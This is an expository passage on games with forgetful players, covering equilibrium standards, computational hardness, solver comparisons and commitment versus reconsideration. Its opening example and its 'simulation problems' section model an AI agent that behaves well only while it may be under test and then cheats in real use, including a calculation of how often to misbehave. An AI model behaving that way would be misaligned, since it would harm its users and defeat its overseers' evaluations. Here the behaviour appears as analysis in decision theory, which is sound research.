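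In another example, from Berker and colleagues, forgetting benefits both sides. Alice can try out an investment bot in a free trial and then decide whether to trust it with her money. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, it cooperates throughout, because cheating would probably expose it during the trial. With perfect recall, it would behave well in the trial and then take the money. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving both worse off.

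## Computing the answer under each standard

We found the driver's best plan by maximizing a quadratic in one unknown. The same method applies to any forgetful player, but each extra information set adds unknowns, and the computation can grow very quickly. The multiselves tests cover only limited changes to a plan, so some of their equilibria are much easier to find.

### The payoff as a polynomial

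To write down a plan's ex ante payoff, we take each end point of the tree, multiply its payoff by the probabilities of all the moves that lead there, and add up the results. If the driver exits with probability e and continues with probability c, this gives

0 · e + 4 · c · e + 1 · c · c = 4ce + c²

Substituting p for c and 1 − p for e gives 4p − 3p², as before. A larger game has one unknown for each action at each information set. The unknowns can't be negative, and those at the same information set must add up to 1. The ex ante problem is to choose values that maximize the polynomial under these constraints.

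The square appears because the driver can pass through the same information set twice. The match-nature player can't. Let a and b be that player's probabilities of continuing after a left and a right move, and l the probability of calling left. The expected payoff is

2 + a(9l − 8)/2 + b(1 − 3l)

If we fix any two of these unknowns, the payoff is a straight-line function of the third, so we can move the third to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the higher payoff, without losing anything. Repeating this for each unknown turns any randomized plan into a deterministic one that is at least as good. We then have a finite number of plans to compare, but that number doubles with every extra two-action information set.

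Any polynomial of this kind also has a matching game. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 2x²y − 3xyz. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. For the first term, the player chooses twice at the information set for x and once at the set for y, and gets 4 for going left every time. For the second, the player chooses once each at the sets for x, y and z, and gets −6 for going left every time. Every other outcome gives 0. A fast method for solving games with forgetful players would therefore solve a very wide range of polynomial problems.

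Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give a game that separates the ex ante optimum from the two multiselves equilibria. The player goes left, centre or right. After going left, the player makes the same choice again without knowing that it is the second time. The last choice is between X and Y. Going left, then right, then choosing X yields 5. Going right the first time and then choosing Y yields 1. Everything else yields 0. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of left, right, X and Y, the expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

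- An ex ante optimum is the highest point of the polynomial. Here the player mixes left and right equally and then chooses X, for 1.25.
- At an EDT equilibrium, changing the probabilities at one information set can't raise the polynomial. Going right and then choosing Y passes, for 1.
- At a CDT equilibrium, the slopes of the polynomial offer no gain at any information set. Going to the centre and planning X passes, for 0, because a single change to left or right earns nothing.

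In optimization, a point of the last kind is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point.

The full ex post test, which lets the player revise all later actions, requires a different calculation. The driver at an exit maximized 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q², but those coefficients came from the plan he already had. We therefore have to look for a plan that a player who already holds it cannot improve by revising his later actions. The match-nature game has no such plan.

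### How hard each problem is

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any such problem.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that a computer can find a lone player's optimal strategy in polynomial time if the player has perfect recall. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether the player can expect a payoff of at least t is NP-hard. Answering this exactly is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Allowing approximation makes the problem only a little easier. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the computer only has to distinguish games where the player can expect at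 least t from games where no plan yields more than t − ε, the problem is still NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) for any fixed ε below 1/8.

Computing the answer can be hard even in small trees. The 2023 paper proves NP-hardness for players who are never absentminded, in trees three moves deep with three actions per information set. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves NP-hardness for games with two moves, both at a single information set, and no chance moves. The difficulty there comes from the number of actions.

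*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players. The table gives the results at inverse-exponential precision, where the permitted error may be as small as 2⁻ⁿ for a game of size n.

| Standard | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimum or Nash equilibrium | Can the player get t? NP-complete | Does an equilibrium exist? Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
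| EDT equilibrium | Find one: PLS-complete, if the number of actions per information set has a fixed limit | Does one exist? Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| CDT equilibrium | Find one: CLS-complete | Find one: PPAD-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a plan that no reply can beat?", which most researchers believe are harder than NP. The other three classes contain search problems that always have a solution. PLS covers searches that improve a solution step by step, PPAD covers searches for a fixed point, and CLS contains the problems in both. Researchers believe none of these classes has a polynomial-time method that solves all its problems.

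At inverse-polynomial precision, where the allowed error shrinks only like 1/n or 1/n², a computer can find a single player's CDT equilibrium in polynomial time. It can also find an EDT equilibrium in polynomial time if the number of actions per information set has a fixed limit. Without that limit, the problem is hard again, because in a game with one information set an EDT equilibrium is an ex ante optimum. For several players, deciding whether a Nash or EDT equilibrium exists remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

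CDT equilibria are also easier to check than EDT equilibria. Under CDT, the gain from changing the present action is linear in the new probabilities, so it is enough to try each action once. Checking an EDT equilibrium requires maximizing a polynomial at each information set.

The proof for Nash equilibrium shows why it is hard to decide whether one exists. Bob can end the game at once or continue. If he continues, chance determines whether the players reach a game without an equilibrium or Alice faces a decision problem alone. The whole game therefore has an equilibrium only if Bob ends it. He will do that only if Alice can reach a target payoff in her decision problem, so deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether she can reach that target.

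The permitted error can be measured before play (ex ante) or at the information set. If it is measured before play, an approximate equilibrium can include a large mistake at a point that play rarely reaches. In the 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues measure gains ex ante, which they think suits AI agents and teams better. They also avoid having to assign beliefs at points that play never reaches.

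### Games with an easy optimum

Some kinds of forgetting leave the ex ante problem tractable:

- With A-loss recall, where players forget only their own actions, a computer can find a lone player's optimum in polynomial time.
- In skew well-formed games, the situations that a player confuses are similar enough for a standard method for perfect recall, counterfactual regret minimization, to keep its guarantees.
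- If a lone player faces no chance moves and is never absentminded, some deterministic plan leads straight to the best end point.
- If the total number of actions has a fixed limit, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the tree. A driver with one information set and a thousand exits is an example.
- If the polynomial is concave, so that it has no separate peaks, and a certain algebraic formula proves this, one convex optimization problem gives the answer.

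The driver's polynomial is concave, since 4p − 3p² has a second derivative of −6 everywhere.

### Searching for a CDT equilibrium

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared eight algorithms for games outside these classes, using 61 one-player problems with trees of 86 to about 23 million nodes. Some are simulation problems, in which an agent can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Others are detection problems, in which an agent searches a network for members of hidden groups but must forget every unsuccessful guess to protect privacy. The remaining problems have random trees and payoffs.

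In the simplest simulation problem, a tester runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and uses the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. An agent that behaves badly in a test gets 0. In real use, it gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g, it expects

(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

The polynomial is highest at g ≈ 0.55, where its value is 2.43. But g = 0, where its value is 2, is also a CDT equilibrium, because the polynomial falls at first as g rises from 0. A program that starts with g below about 0.02 and follows the slope will stop at 0.

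One of the eight programs, the commercial solver Gurobi, looks for the global optimum. The other seven use slopes to guide their search: gradient descent, two variants of it, and four versions of regret matching. One version, RM+, keeps a score for each action. In each round, it adds the amount by which the action would have beaten the current mixture, resets negative scores to zero, and then chooses actions in proportion to their scores. For the driver, if RM+ starts with a probability of 1/2 of continuing, the next four probabilities are 1, 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, the last two of which are close to the optimum of 2/3.

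Most runs had a limit of four hours. The slope-following programs ran from 12 random starting points, and the researchers reported the median.

| Program | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best payoff, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, a gradient variant | 98% | 61% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |

AMSGrad's high rate of convergence came partly from tuning, since the researchers tried 27 settings on each problem and kept the fastest. RM+ has no settings to tune. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, RM+ found the optimum in one second, while Gurobi took over four minutes to find it.

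RM+ also found the optimum in every other simulation or detection problem that Gurobi solved. It did worse on random problems. In one with 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 25 minutes to establish that the optimum was 0.53, while RM+ stopped at 0.50 in under a second.

Much larger losses are possible. The 2026 paper constructs polynomials such as (x¹⁰ − 0.1)²/0.1, with x between 0 and 1. The highest payoff is 8.1, at x = 1. But the slope points towards 0 from any starting point below about 0.79, so most random starts end at x = 0, with a payoff of 0.1.

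### Proving that a plan is optimal

Sum-of-squares methods can prove that no better plan exists. For the driver,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it is never negative, and no plan can be worth more than 4/3. In a larger game, the computer looks for the smallest bound it can prove with a formula of this type. The formula may also use the fact that probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Each level of the method allows formulas of higher degree than the one before, and requires solving a convex problem called a semidefinite program.

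Zheng and colleagues show that the bounds approach the optimum in every one-player game. For almost all payoffs, a variant of the method reaches the optimum at some finite level. If the player is never absentminded and has ℓ information sets, another variant is exact by level ℓ + 1. With several players, a related procedure finds a Nash equilibrium or proves that none exists, although it may never finish in exceptional games.

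The guarantee at level ℓ + 1 has limited practical value. The program at that level uses a matrix with at least one row for every deterministic plan. A player who is never absentminded always has an optimal plan among these, so a computer could compare them all instead of solving the program.

In experiments on random polynomials with three actions per information set, the method proved the optimum in every case reported, at the lowest level that the polynomial's degree allows. With degree 4, the average time was 0.02 seconds for two information sets but 44 minutes for nine. With two information sets, raising the degree to 16 increased the time to 28 minutes.

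Zheng and colleagues compared this with projected gradient ascent, which follows the slope, using 100 random starts per game. On average, between 71% and 88% of starts reached the optimum, depending on the size of the game. In the hardest games only about 1% did, so there would be roughly a one in three chance that all 100 starts missed it. Projected gradient ascent also doesn't show whether it has found the optimum.

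### How much payoff forgetting costs

Berker and colleagues measure the value of recall by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores only what the player once knew, so it doesn't reveal chance moves the player never saw. The driver would get 4 if he could remember passing an exit, and his best plan without memory is worth 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

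They also bound this ratio without solving the game. To get home, the driver has to continue once and exit once. If he chooses each action with probability 1/2, he gets home with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so his best plan is worth at least 4 · 1/4 = 1. The ratio is therefore at most 4. In larger games, the loss can grow exponentially with n, the number of moves. A player who must go left n/2 times and then right n/2 times, with no memory between moves, gets 2⁻ⁿ instead of 1.

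Forgetting a chance move can also lower the player's payoff. If chance picks one of n actions and the player must copy it twice but forgets it after the first copy, the payoff falls from 1 to 1/n. When a game has both chance moves and absentmindedness, Berker and colleagues multiply the two bounds.

These figures are for a player who finds an ex ante optimum. The best EDT and CDT equilibria of a one-player game give the same ratio, because the optimum is one of them. The worst equilibria can give a ratio close to zero, so gaining memory can make the player worse off. Memory splits an information set, and one of the new sets may lie off the path of play. A bad choice planned at that set can make going there look unwise, and because the player never goes there, the bad choice passes both the EDT and CDT tests. The ratio is at least 1 again if the equilibrium must also prescribe good choices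 after small errors, as in Lambert and colleagues' multiselves Nash equilibrium.

Some games limit how bad an EDT equilibrium can be. Suppose there is a fixed plan such that, whatever the player's current strategy, switching to the plan at one randomly chosen information set yields an average payoff of at least λ · optimum − μu, where u is the current payoff. At an EDT equilibrium, no such switch helps, so u ≥ λ · optimum − μu, which means u is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum.

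### Whether an easier standard is a better one

A standard that no player can apply gives little guidance, which counts in favour of CDT equilibrium. With several players, a CDT equilibrium also has the advantage of always existing. But how easy it is to compute depends on the precision required, so if ease decided which standard to adopt, the right standard for a lone player could change with that precision.

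Finding a CDT equilibrium also stops being easy when the player wants a good one. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a CDT equilibrium worth at least t, as expected, because the best one is the ex ante optimum. They present CDT equilibria as a relaxation to use when the optimum is too hard to compute, and the 2026 comparison ranks programs by the ex ante payoff of the plans they find. In that work, the programs aim for the ex ante optimum but stop when a plan passes the CDT test, so ease of computation is a reason to settle for a CDT equilibrium.

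A theorist who wants to predict behaviour has more reason to care about computation, because players may be unable to follow a plan they can't find. But the difficulty of computing a plan doesn't explain the original disagreement, because the driver can find both the plan that is best when judged from the bar and the plan he would never revise with a few lines of algebra, and the two still differ.

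## Choosing the standard: commitment, reconsideration and the case for each

With the same payoffs, the driver gets one answer in the bar and another at the exit, so more calculation will not tell him which to act on. The arguments for each answer depend on who chooses the strategy and whether anyone can change it after play begins.

### The case for judging a strategy before play

Suppose a firm has to install the same machine in a thousand terminals, half of which will receive input 0 and half input 1. It can choose M0 or M1 from the two-input game. M0 earns 2 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, for a total of 3,000. M1 earns 2.25 on input 0 and 3.25 on input 1, for a total of 2,750.

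An engineer at a terminal that has just read a 0 would see a gain of 0.25 from using M1. But if the firm used M1 everywhere, it would gain 0.25 at 500 terminals and lose 0.75 at the other 500. Those other terminals took the branch that this one did not, so the loss there is real. Natural selection works similarly, because a program spreads according to how well its carriers do across all the inputs they meet.

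Piccione and Rubinstein describe another case, which they credit to John Isbell. An organisation has many agents who share its interests but act at different times. Either it has to keep their instructions simple, or the agents can't tell each other what they have seen. The full set of instructions is a strategy, and whoever writes it doesn't yet know which situations will arise.

The argument is weaker for one person who plays once, because no other terminal bears the loss. Still, Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the driver's best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. A driver who could bind himself in the bar would choose to exit with probability 1/3, and he would learn nothing on the road that gave him a reason to regret it.

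This argument assumes that the player can commit, but a player with full power to commit might also make threats that the sequential version of the ex ante test rules out. In the entry game, an incumbent who could visibly bind itself to fight would keep the entrant out and earn 5 instead of 2. The players Halpern and Pass have in mind keep to a plan when changing it would affect other branches, but they do not adopt a plan with a flaw they could fix without such effects. This fairly describes a careful planner whose opponents cannot see the plan, but a planner whose opponents can see it may have good reason to leave the flaw in.

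### The case for judging it from where play stands

Halpern and Pass also use the match-nature game to put the opposing case. Once chance has moved left, the player knows that the branch on the right will not occur, and so seems to have no reason to care what a new plan would do there. Similarly, in the two-input game, a player at q1 who switches to M1 loses 0.75 only once, because the loss on input 1 will never occur.

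The argument can be about prediction or advice. If a player is free to change course and gains by it, an observer who expects the original plan to continue will probably be wrong, and so will an opponent who relies on it. As advice, the argument is that a player should choose the best remaining option.

The ex post test also requires some power to commit. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that their definition of time consistency presumes that the player can commit to a future course of action. If the player knows that another revision is possible later, they write, "expectations of commitments are naive". The driver would want to revise his new plan too, and repeated revisions would converge on the time-consistent plan. The payoff of 1.8 that made the first revision attractive depended on his keeping to the revised plan.

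Both tests therefore assume that the player can commit, either before play or from the present point onwards. The modified multiselves test assumes that the player controls only the present action. Piccione and Rubinstein objected to this assumption in the driver's case, because a change at one exit may be evidence of the same change at the next.

### An older dispute about changing course

Decision theorists were already debating whether to keep to a plan before the driver's problem appeared. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, reviews this debate and begins with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Never starting is second best, and addiction is worst. Once the person has started, though, they will prefer continuing to stopping. Lotito describes three ways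 to choose:

- A myopic person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts.
- A resolute person starts and then stops as planned, in spite of wanting to continue.

The driver could choose in the same three ways. If he is myopic, he departs from his plan whenever he reaches an exit, and averages a payoff of 1. If he is sophisticated, he adopts the only plan he would not revise, and averages about 1.19. If he is resolute, he keeps to the best plan and averages 4/3.

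The drug changes what the person wants, whereas the driver's preferences stay the same, so the Allais paradox is a closer parallel. With probability 0.89, a person receives a fixed prize, which is $1 million in one version and nothing in the other. Otherwise, the person chooses between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11.

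When people choose in advance, they most often choose A in the first version and B in the second. This violates expected utility theory, because within each version the fixed prize adds the same amount to both options. Howard Raiffa considered a person who chooses only after learning that they will not receive the fixed prize. The choice between A and B is then the same in both versions, so someone who considers only what remains must choose the same option in both and break one of the two plans.

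Hammond answers that only the remaining tree should count. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) continues this approach, which covers both whole decision trees and the "continuation subtrees" that begin partway through them. In Hammond's theory, people choose by consequences alone and behave the same way at a decision point whether it begins a tree or lies inside a larger one. The theory rules out the Allais pattern and, with a continuity condition, implies that people maximize expected utility. The central idea is usually called consequentialism, which Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, describes as ignoring the history in the decision tree.

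Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this for people whose preferences do not separate across branches. He argues that a risk someone has already borne can still affect what they want next. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, she still has one treat and two children, but she gives the treat to the winner and sees no reason to toss again. Likewise, a person can choose A in one version of the Allais problem and B in the other, and carry out both plans.

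Someone who chooses this way has to remember the branches that did not occur, which is a strong requirement for a forgetful player. The match-nature player at the call, for example, cannot tell which branch occurred.

The philosopher Edward McClennen's solution is resolute choice, in which the person keeps to the plan even though they now prefer something else. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan must be defensible both when the person makes it and when the time comes to act. The defence is that coordinating choices over time saves resources that the person values on both occasions.

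The example of the clerk's manual shows when this defence works. Once a difficult file is on her desk, the clerk gets a payoff of 4 if she keeps to her plan and guesses, or 6 if she adopts the manual. If this is her only file, keeping to the plan loses her 2 and saves her nothing, so she can't defend the plan at that moment.

Suppose that more files will follow and that the manual, once adopted, takes 2 off her payoff on all of them. She gains 2 today and loses an average of 1 on each later file. With three or more files still to come, she should refuse the manual even by the ex post test, because the losses that were on other branches are now on later files, where she will bear them herself.

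### How a cost on the whole strategy ties the branches together

In an ordinary decision tree, let pₖ be the probability of branch k and aₖ what the plan does there. The expected payoff is

p₁u₁(a₁) + p₂u₂(a₂) + … + pₙuₙ(aₙ)

Each term depends on what the plan does on one branch, so the player can find the best action for each branch separately. If the strategy as a whole has a cost, the expected payoff becomes

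p₁u₁(a₁) + p₂u₂(a₂) + … + pₙuₙ(aₙ) − C(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Changing a₁ can now change the amount deducted on every branch, and the best choice of a₁ may depend on a₂.

Suppose the clerk's manual would also help with routine files, adding 1.5 to her payoff on each before its cost of 2 per file. Using it only for difficult files would add an average of 4 · 1/4 = 1 per file, and using it only for routine files would add 1.5 · 3/4 = 1.125, both less than its cost. Using it for both would add 2.125, which is more than its cost. Whether she should use it for difficult files therefore depends on what she does with routine ones, just as many people's choice between A and B depends on the fixed prize.

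Under Machina's approach, the clerk judges the manual as part of the whole plan, even with a difficult file in front of her. This gives the same answer as the ex ante test, but his reason only partly applies here, because his agent has actually borne a risk. If the clerk adopts the manual only after a difficult file arrives, nobody bears the loss it would have caused on a routine file, since no routine file came. The defender of the ex ante test has to point to someone who does bear that loss, such as the firm with a thousand terminals.

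Hammond's approach doesn't automatically favour the ex post test either. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* observes that game theorists usually assume a strong form of consequentialism when they attach utilities to terminal histories. If unused states lower a player's utility, those histories must also record which machine the player has. Halpern and Pass do this in the published version of their paper on machine games, where the tree begins with each player choosing a machine, which then determines all of that player's moves.

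In that tree, payoffs separate across branches again, because every branch after the choice of M0 has M0's costs. At q1, the remaining tree contains only M0's blank output, so a player who considers only what remains has nothing to reconsider. Switching to M1 would mean jumping to a part of the tree that follows a different first move.

We could add the switch to the tree as a move, with the 0.75 due only if the player makes it. A planner could then include the switch from the start, and the two tests would agree. In this game, the tests disagree only if the player can make a change at q1 that a plan could not include.

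### Writing the chance to reconsider into the game

Halpern and Pass remove this mismatch by making reconsideration part of the game. At each decision point, the player gets an opportunity to reconsider with a small probability ε and otherwise moves as usual. A player who changes strategy remembers the new one, so later decision points belong to different information sets from the original ones. Before the game starts, the player plans what to do both in ordinary play and when reconsidering.

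For the driver, let p be the probability of continuing at an ordinary exit and q the probability of continuing when he reconsiders. If he reconsiders at the first exit, q also applies at the second. His expected payoff before the trip is

ε(4q − 3q²) + (1 − ε)p[ε(4 − 3q) + (1 − ε)(4 − 3p)]

The first term covers trips on which he reconsiders at the first exit. On the others, he passes that exit with probability p and reaches the second, where he may or may not get a chance to reconsider. For small ε, the best values satisfy

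q = 2/3 − (1 − ε)p/2

p = 2/3 + ε(4 − 3q)/(6(1 − ε))

As ε goes to zero, p approaches 2/3 and q approaches 1/3, so the driver's probability of exiting approaches 1/3 ordinarily and 2/3 when he reconsiders. With ε = 0.01, these probabilities are about 0.328 and 0.666.

These are the same numbers that seemed to conflict in the original problem, but here the driver chooses both in the bar, for different circumstances, and has no reason to change either. When he gets a chance to reconsider, he assigns a probability of about 3/5 to being at the first exit and knows that his new plan will also govern any later exit. With ε = 0.01, these chances raise the value of the trip slightly, from 1.3333 to about 1.3367, because they sometimes let him act differently at the two exits.

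Halpern and Pass use these games to define an interim equilibrium for the original game. The plan must be best before play, and as ε goes to zero, the player's behaviour on reconsidering must approach the ordinary behaviour. The driver has no such equilibrium because no plan meets both requirements. If his ordinary plan were to exit with probability 5/9, he would keep to it on reconsidering, but he would not choose that plan in the bar.

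The match-nature game works similarly. Ordinarily, the player follows plan R, which is worth 3. If the player gets to reconsider after a left move, they continue and call left. If they get to reconsider after a right move, they keep to plan R. The player remembers the decision, so the two calls now belong to separate information sets, and the occasions when the player gets to reconsider are worth 3.5 on average.

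### What these results assume

Halpern and Pass stress that their approach relies on many assumptions, including these three:

- The probability of reconsidering is the same at every point.
- The player can reconsider only once.
- The player remembers the new strategy.

The driver's best choice depends heavily on the first assumption. As the probabilities of reconsidering go to zero, if the second exit is twice as likely as the first to offer a chance to reconsider, he should exit for certain when he gets one. If it is half as likely, he should exit with probability 1/2. If only the first exit offers a chance, he knows where he is and keeps to 1/3. He also keeps to 1/3 under Halpern's rule that he reconsiders on his first visit. Halpern and Pass argue that if the decision to reconsider depends only on the information set, reconsideration must happen on the first visit or not at all, and that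 their ex ante test already covers that case.

The limit to one chance makes little difference when ε is tiny, because two chances on the same trip would be rarer still. The best plan does depend on the size of ε. With ε = 1/2, the driver should exit only when he reconsiders, and then with probability 7/12, for an average of 1.51. With ε = 1, he always reconsiders at the first exit, and his best plan is again to exit with probability 1/3.

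The assumption about memory is the hardest to accept. The driver remembers his new plan at the second exit but does not work out that he must be at the second exit if he made the plan at an earlier one. If he could work that out, he should continue whenever he reconsiders and take the next exit. Given his belief of 3/5 that he is at the first exit, this plan is worth (3/5) · 4 + (2/5) · 1 = 2.8, while exiting immediately is worth 1.6.

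If the driver forgets the change completely, the second exit after a reconsideration belongs to the same information set as the ordinary exits. He can then change only his present action, as in the modified multiselves test. Suppose ε = 0.01 and he ordinarily exits with probability 1/3. His action on reconsidering can then change the value of the trip by at most 0.0002. If he instead remembers the new plan, raising his exit probability on those occasions from 1/3 to 2/3 adds about 0.0033.

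| What the driver remembers at the next exit | What he should do on reconsidering, for very small ε |
|---|---|
| The new plan, but not that he has passed an exit | Exit with probability 2/3 |
| The new plan, and that he made it at an earlier exit | Continue, then take the next exit |
| Nothing | Almost no reason to depart from 1/3 |

Halpern and Pass state that when players forget the change, the ex ante equilibria of these games correspond exactly to Lambert and colleagues' multiselves sequential equilibria as ε goes to zero. This cannot be true in general, because in a one-player game every ex ante equilibrium is optimal, but some multiselves equilibria are not. One example is the driver's plan of always exiting in the version where never exiting has twice the payoff.

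Reconsideration games let us use the ex ante test throughout, but the modeller must first decide when players reconsider and what they remember. Piccione and Rubinstein had already said that they were not surprised that the paradox disappeared under specific assumptions, and that the assumptions proposed by different scholars differed widely.

### Why the player forgets

Halpern and Pass conclude that the right kind of equilibrium depends partly on why the player has imperfect recall. In the match-nature game, the player cannot remember. In the two-input game, which has the same payoffs, the player could remember by using an extra state but finds the penalty for it too high. Only this second player can make the switch that the ex post test favours, by accepting the penalty.

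Halpern and Pass think something like the ex post test is appropriate when players choose to forget, as in machine games. They also find the ex ante view reasonable there, because a player can think through the options, including those off the path, before committing to a machine. Neither of their definitions includes a penalty for thinking about a change, and they suggest that an ex post test with such a penalty would also make sense.

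A modeller can also impose forgetting on a machine game by limiting which machines are allowed, as Halpern and Pass do. Then no allowed machine makes the match-nature switch, as long as a change on one branch cannot rewrite instructions used on another.

Some players have the information but do not use it. In a model by Philipp Wichardt that Halpern and Pass discuss, people do not fully distinguish between decisions that seem similar, so the modeller puts points with the same available moves into one information set. A reminder might be enough for such a player to see the difference. The modeller must decide whether a player who stops to reconsider would also notice the difference.

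We can treat a bridge partnership as one forgetful player, even though neither partner has forgotten anything. The partners can't tell each other about a change of plan, so they have to rely on what they agreed before the deal.

### Four questions to ask before choosing a test

Consider an emergency checklist that an airline carries on all its flights. An extra page would help with one rare fault but would slow the crew down in every other emergency. A crew facing that fault would want the page. To decide how to judge the checklist, we can ask:

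1. Who chooses? The airline writes one checklist for all its crews, so it should compare average results over all emergencies. A crew choosing only for its own flight would have less reason to do so.
2. When can anyone make a change? The airline can add a page between flights, but a crew in the air can't. The crew can skip a page, however, so skipping belongs in the model as a move.
3. What will people remember? If a later item assumes that the crew completed the skipped page, they need to remember that they skipped it. If they might forget, they should judge the skip on the assumption that they will follow the rest of the checklist as written.
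4. Who pays on the other branches? Passengers in other emergencies bear the delay from an extra page, so the airline should count it. If one crew skips a page, the other flights are unaffected.

The right time to judge a change can differ even between two changes to the same checklist. The airline should judge an extra page before any flight, because every crew will have to carry it. Skipping a page can be judged either before the flight or during the emergency, with the same result, as long as the crew could have planned to skip it and skipping it affects only that emergency.
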